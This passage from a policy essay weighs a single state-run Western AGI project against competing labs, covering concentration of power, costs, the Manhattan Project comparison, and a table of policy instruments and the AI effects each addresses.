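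Concentration of power is an even more serious objection. If the state ran the only frontier laboratory, no company could refuse government demands the way Anthropic did over mass surveillance, and citizens would depend on the courts, Congress and the project's own staff to prevent abuse. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, Hadshar and Davidson (2024) give this risk a lot of weight and tentatively conclude that a single project would be a bad idea.

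A merger would end the competition that has driven progress. Anthropic and OpenAI were roughly tied for the best model in November 2026, and each can learn from the other's successes. A single project that chose the wrong technical approach might take years to notice. Customers would also have no alternative supplier, a position the Pentagon now regrets putting itself in with Claude.

The comparison with the atomic bomb is also weak. The original Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, which is more than $30 billion in today's money, and produced a weapon with one buyer. Four companies plan to invest about 20 times that inflation-adjusted amount in 2026 alone, and they expect customers to pay for it. OpenAI says a billion people use ChatGPT. A secret project would have to either run a vast commercial service or give up the revenue. Buying OpenAI and Anthropic at their recent values would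 also cost about $3 trillion. A smaller state laboratory for classified work would avoid most of these problems, and the Genesis Mission shows that the state can direct research without taking over the companies.

### Matching instruments to effects

These forms of involvement address different effects of AI, so success with one doesn't make the others unnecessary. The table includes testing for comparison.

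| Instrument | Helps most with | Does little about |
|---|---|---|
| Grants for chip factories | Dependence on foreign suppliers | Misuse of models |
| Public computing centres | Access for researchers and smaller firms | Dependence on foreign chips |
| Passive shares or a wealth fund | Sharing financial gains | Cyber attacks and biological weapons |
| Half the shares, with votes | Sharing gains and blocking harmful decisions | Foreign models and free open models |
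| Testing before release | Cyber and biological misuse | Job losses and the distribution of gains |
| State-run project | Theft of models and military control | Abuse of power by the state |

A 5% government stake in OpenAI would not make it harder for criminals to use the company's models to find software flaws. Testing the models might reveal that danger, but it would not provide income for a graduate who can't find a first job. Voting shares are the only kind of ownership in the table that could directly affect misuse, and only if the voters understood the risks and were willing to lose money.

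Even a successful wealth fund would share the gains only within one country. Call-centre workers in Manila may lose work to American AI models but would receive nothing from an American fund. Their government can't tax OpenAI's shares, so it would have to raise money at home to help them.
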